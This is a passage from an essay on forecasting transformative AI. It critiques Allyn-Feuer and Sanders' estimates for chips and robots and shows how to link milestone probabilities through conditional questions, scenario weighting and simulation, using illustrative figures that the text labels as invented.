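Of the six improvements, only strained silicon took less than the 16 years that remain before 2043. If AI had halved all these times, four of the six would have fitted within 16 years. But some of the delay may have occurred because manufacturers didn't need the improvements yet, in which case they could have moved faster.

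Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect early AGIs to make little difference here, because thousands of clever people have worked on the same problems for decades. They point out that AlphaZero mostly rediscovered chess openings that people had played for centuries, and that it lost 24 of 1,200 games against the leading chess program. But chess is unusually well explored, and there may be much more left to find in robotics, where people have been building humanoid machines in large numbers for only a few years.

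They left some room for AI to speed up manufacturing. Their table includes a 5% chance that wafer production grows by 85% a year for 15 years, which they describe as a deliberately humble estimate. A forecaster who expects AI to transform construction should therefore raise that 5%, but by less than this expectation alone would suggest, because the 5% already accounts for some of the effect.

Investment may link the physical milestones sooner than research does. Impressive software leads investors to pay for chips, power stations and robots years before AI can design better ones. Chip production has grown much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected in 2023, and the use of AI to design chips can hardly be the main reason. If AI disappointed investors, spending on chips, power stations and robots could fall together.

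As with robots, an early start matters, because if AI takes over research in 2029, there is time for several rounds of factories, each built with better tools than the last.

### Asking about linked milestones

The simplest way to find out how a forecaster connects two milestones is to ask for the chance of the later one twice, first assuming the earlier one is reached and then assuming it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI automates most AI research by 2032, a 50% chance of cheap robots by 2043, and an 80% chance of cheap robots if research is automated. Those answers imply a 20% chance of cheap robots if it isn't. If the forecaster would rather say 40%, they have to raise the overall chance of cheap robots to 60% or change one of their other answers.

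The condition has to be something people can observe. Epoch AI has divided the research workflow of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A forecaster could define "most AI research" as a rating of at least 4 on three-quarters of the tasks. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, and it describes the list as a first attempt, but this definition is still much clearer than "AI does AI research".

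Another useful check is to estimate the steps in a different order. In a footnote, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention that it might make more sense to estimate chip production assuming nothing derails it than to estimate the chance of derailment assuming enough chips are made. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of enough chips and, if there are enough, an 80% chance of avoiding a disruptive war. The chance of both is 48%. If the same person starts with the war and gives a 70% chance of avoiding it, the chance of enough chips without a war has to be about 69%. Someone who answers 60% again has probably not considered what a war would do to chip factories.

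One reader of the paper proposed asking for a single probability that war, regulation, a depression or anything else derails progress, so that the forecaster doesn't have to work out how these risks overlap. But the unpacking effect would probably make this estimate lower than one built from a list of separate risks, so it is worth asking both ways and looking into any large difference.

If one common cause affects many steps, it is easier to describe a few scenarios, estimate every step within each, and weight the results. The figures below are invented to show the method:

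| Step | AI automates research early | AI does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Fast learning | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Low inference cost | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Robots | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Chips and power | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| No derailment | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| **All six** | **11.3%** | **0.2%** | |

If the two scenarios are equally likely, the forecast is 5.7%. Multiplying the averages in the last column would give 2.8%, about half as much. If early automation didn't also make a derailment more likely, and the chance of no derailment were 60% in both columns, the forecast would be 8.6%.

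Nearly all of the 5.7% comes from the early scenario, so the weight given to that scenario largely determines the result. At a weight of 20% the forecast is 2.4%, and at 80% it is 9.1%. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore reach forecasts that differ by a factor of almost four, solely because they disagree about the weight. The steps within each scenario also have to be conditional on one another, because two scenarios can't capture every dependence between them.

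Forecasters can go further and simulate a date for each milestone, as the AI Futures Project does. Suppose the necessary software is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2029, 2034, 2039 or 2044, and building enough robots takes six years after that. The software arrives before 2043 in three of the four cases, and the robots are also ready by then in two of them, so the chance of having both is 50%. A forecaster who multiplied the 75% for software by the 50% for robots would count the risk of late software twice and get 37.5%.

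If AI cut the building time to three years, software arriving at the end of 2039 would also be early enough, and the chance would rise to 75%. A forecaster who is unsure whether AI could do that can also draw the building time at random, making short times more common in the runs where AI takes over research early.
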